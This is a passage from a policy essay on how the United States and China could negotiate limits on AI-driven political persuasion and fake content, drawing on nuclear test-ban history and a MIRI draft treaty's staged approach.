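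The 1963 treaty also had the unwelcome effect of weakening public opposition to nuclear testing. Much of that opposition had come from fear of radioactive fallout, which subsided once the explosions moved underground. The United States and the Soviet Union went on to conduct more than a thousand underground tests. Labels on AI content could have a similar effect. If voters saw fewer fake videos, politicians would have less reason to negotiate about chatbots that argue with people in private.

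In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. From a distance, scientists had to estimate the size of an explosion from its shock waves, whose strength depends on the rock they pass through. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, and American and Soviet experts disagreed about the measurements. In 1988, in the Joint Verification Experiment, scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. Brundage and Werner suggest this experiment as a model for AI. The governments then agreed on new rules for measurement, and the treaty took effect in December 1990, 16 years after they had signed it.

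Compliance with a cap on persuasion capability would also be hard to measure, because a model's score depends on the audience and the language, much as a seismic reading of a nuclear test depends on the rock. Experience with the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests suggests that the United States and China should measure some models together before they negotiate the cap.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, and more than 300 monitoring stations around the world support it. The United States and China signed it on the first day. McGuire says that China has long refused substantive arms control with the United States, but China's signature is some evidence that it will accept a limit while it is behind. China had carried out 45 tests by then, and the United States more than a thousand. However, China finished its last series less than two months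 before signing and has never ratified the treaty. The US Senate rejected it in 1999. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries have all ratified it.

North Korea was the only country known to have conducted a nuclear explosion between 1999 and 2025. Governments mostly kept to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty even though it had no legal force. Good detection probably helped, since any large test would have become public within hours. An operation that persuades voters through private messages would not be detected so easily.

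### The stages in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues set out six stages by which the United States and China could reach their full treaty. In the first, the governments would make the promises on prohibited uses and cyberattacks described earlier, and begin tracking chips and researching ways to verify limits. The second stage would add secure lines between senior AI and cybersecurity officials, advance notice of large training runs, and a confidential annual exchange about the most consequential AI systems. In the third, they would negotiate the limits on training and test the methods for checking how chips are used. The treaty would take effect in the fourth. The last two stages are for solving the problems of superintelligence and then building it safely.

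The draft sets no dates for these stages and no test for when one is complete. The annual exchange in the second stage would cover each system's purpose and capabilities, so the governments could ask each other to declare any system built to influence opinion. An agency with a secret system of this kind would leave it out, but the omission would be a clear breach if someone later exposed the system.

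Once the treaty was in force, the two countries could add limits on persuasion by amending it, for instance at the review conference held every three years, or they could write a separate agreement. Scher and colleagues mention that governments have never amended the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and have instead negotiated new treaties for new problems. A separate agreement seems wiser, because a quarrel over fake accounts would then be less likely to end chip inspections. However, a government caught breaking it would not face the main treaty's penalties.

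The draft's timetable for complaints would also need to change. A government would have 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to clarify it, which is fast for arms control but far too slow for responding to a fake video.

### An illustrative sequence

The sequence below is an illustration. No government has proposed it, and its numbers are assumptions. Each stage would begin only if the one before it had worked.

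| Stage | Duty | Evidence of compliance | Condition for moving on | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Incident consultation | Acknowledge a query within two hours, and blame nobody officially for six | Times of messages, in drills and real cases | 12 months with at least nine in ten queries acknowledged on time | Nobody in Beijing answers |
| 2. Shared labels and tests | Read each other's hidden labels, and run the same persuasion test on the same models | Researchers post labelled files and repeat the tests | Platforms find 90 per cent of labels, and both countries' test results roughly match | People remove the labels |
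| 3. Promise on covert operations | Use no false identities around elections and leadership changes | Monthly counts of accounts, complaints and replies | One such period in each country with no unresolved complaint | Each side denies its operations |
| 4. Limits on models trained to persuade | No state use of such models in politics, and disclosure of such training by developers | Training records, contracts and tests of public chatbots | A review every three years before any tighter limit | Operators adapt open-weight models in secret |

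The first stage could use a message format that Qi proposed for AI accidents. The sender would give the time window, the part of society affected, its confidence about who was responsible, any signs of a hoax, and the steps taken to stop the spread. Qi wants the channel to establish what is happening and leave blame for later. For a fake video, officials would also say whether the event shown took place and whether a company in their country had found the file in its records. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with incidents that are already public, which would let officials practise without revealing secrets.

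The most likely failure is that one side does not answer the other, because this has happened so often. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) lists the cases. After the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Jiang Zemin refused to take Bill Clinton's call for several days. When a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided in 2001, the Foreign Ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

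Freeman and McFarland explain that Chinese officials cannot safely speak to Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response, which can take days. Beijing also suspects that crisis lines encourage the United States to take more risks near China. However, a call got through in 2020, when China feared an American attack and General Mark Milley wanted to reassure his Chinese counterpart. Beijing might therefore respond quickly to a fake suggesting that the United States was about to act, and much more slowly to one that merely embarrassed Washington. A text line would help in both cases, because a junior official could confirm that a message had arrived without replying to its contents.

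In the second stage, researchers in each country would post several hundred labelled images on the other's platforms and check how many of the labels the platforms detected. They would also run the standard before-and-after persuasion experiment on one American and one Chinese open-weight model, with volunteers in both countries. This would be the equivalent of the 1988 experiment. If the researchers could not reproduce each other's results, it would be useful to know that before anyone proposed a cap. If the labels spread, viewers might start to treat unlabelled content as real, and a forger who removed a label by taking a screenshot could then be more convincing than before. Officials would need to tell the public that a missing label does not show whether content is real.

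The third stage would bind both governments when they are most sensitive to interference. China's next Communist Party congress, where the leadership changes, is due in the autumn of 2027, and the next American presidential election is in November 2028. The promise might run from 90 days before each event until a month after it. Even a limited period would prevent much of the possible effect of AI persuasion, since most of that effect fades within months.

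The promise should cover all false identities, whether a person or a machine writes the posts. The 30-day deadline suggested earlier for closing reported accounts would be too long in a 90-day period, so the governments might agree on seven days. The monthly counts would have to start well before the first period. If the number of fake accounts then fell just before the party congress and rose again in the spring, that would be reasonable evidence that Beijing could control them.

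Denial is the most obvious problem, but a third country could also imitate a Chinese operation to break up the agreement. Either government might feel free to run such operations on dates the promise doesn't cover. The promise would also leave out Taiwan's presidential election in January 2028, even though Beijing has a strong interest in the result. That omission might be necessary for both governments to sign.

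Because American courts would probably reject a general cap, the fourth stage would mainly bind governments, which would promise not to buy or use models trained by rewarding them for changing people's opinions. Developers would tell their own regulator about such training, and auditors from the other country could check a summary. Even this reduced version might not work, since an agency could secretly train a small open-weight model on one chip. The fourth stage might remain unfinished for decades, like the comprehensive test ban, but the first three would still be worth having without it.

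### Waiting or acting early

Supporters of waiting can argue that persuasion is the subject most likely to produce accusations. If American negotiators raised it now, they might lose cooperation on biological weapons or runaway AI systems, dangers that could kill people. The two governments also have no record of using the incident channel and no agreed count of fake accounts, so neither could show that a promise was working. If a promise failed publicly, the next one would be harder to obtain.

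*The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay from China Focus, makes a general case for acting early. It estimates that only about two dozen organisations in the two countries work at the frontier of AI, so governments can still deal with each directly. It argues that tariffs and export controls on other goods came too late because thousands of firms had already found ways around them. Open-weight models are beginning to create the same problem in AI.

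For persuasion, part of that window has already closed, because anyone can download open-weight models that are persuasive enough. A limit on models would be weak even if adopted today, and waiting another three years would weaken it further. A limit on what governments do, by contrast, binds police units, militaries and their contractors. The spread of open-weight models does not change who they are, although it does make their work harder to detect. The argument for speed is therefore much stronger for the third stage than for the fourth.

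Persuasion could also prevent the first agreement. A formal treaty would need 67 votes if all 100 senators were present, so 34 senators could defeat it. They could come from the 17 least populous states, which have about 7 per cent of the American population. Opponents could use chatbots to persuade voters in those states on a subject where few people have a settled view, such as foreign inspection of data centres. Accounts that probably originated in China have already posed as Americans in arguments about data centres.

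This danger is real but easy to exaggerate. Those accounts attracted almost no engagement, and few people reply to political chatbots. A president could also avoid the Senate by making a political commitment instead of a treaty. The most determined opponents of a treaty would probably be American, perhaps companies that stood to lose money, and a promise between governments about covert foreign operations would not restrain them. In China, the party can largely decide what the public hears about a treaty, so a foreign campaign against it would have much less effect. The risk to the first agreement justifies making an early promise on covert operations, but not delaying the agreement until that promise is in place.

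Some of the work does not depend on this choice. Researchers can start counting fake accounts without anyone's consent, and engineers can compare labels. When Trump and Xi meet in Miami in mid-December, they could add one sentence extending the incident channel to fabricated content. McGuire considers and rejects waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis to change minds in Beijing. If a fake video brought the two militaries close to a clash, the leaders might accept within months what they refuse now, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did in 1963. They could act faster if their officials had already agreed on a message format and tested each other's labels.
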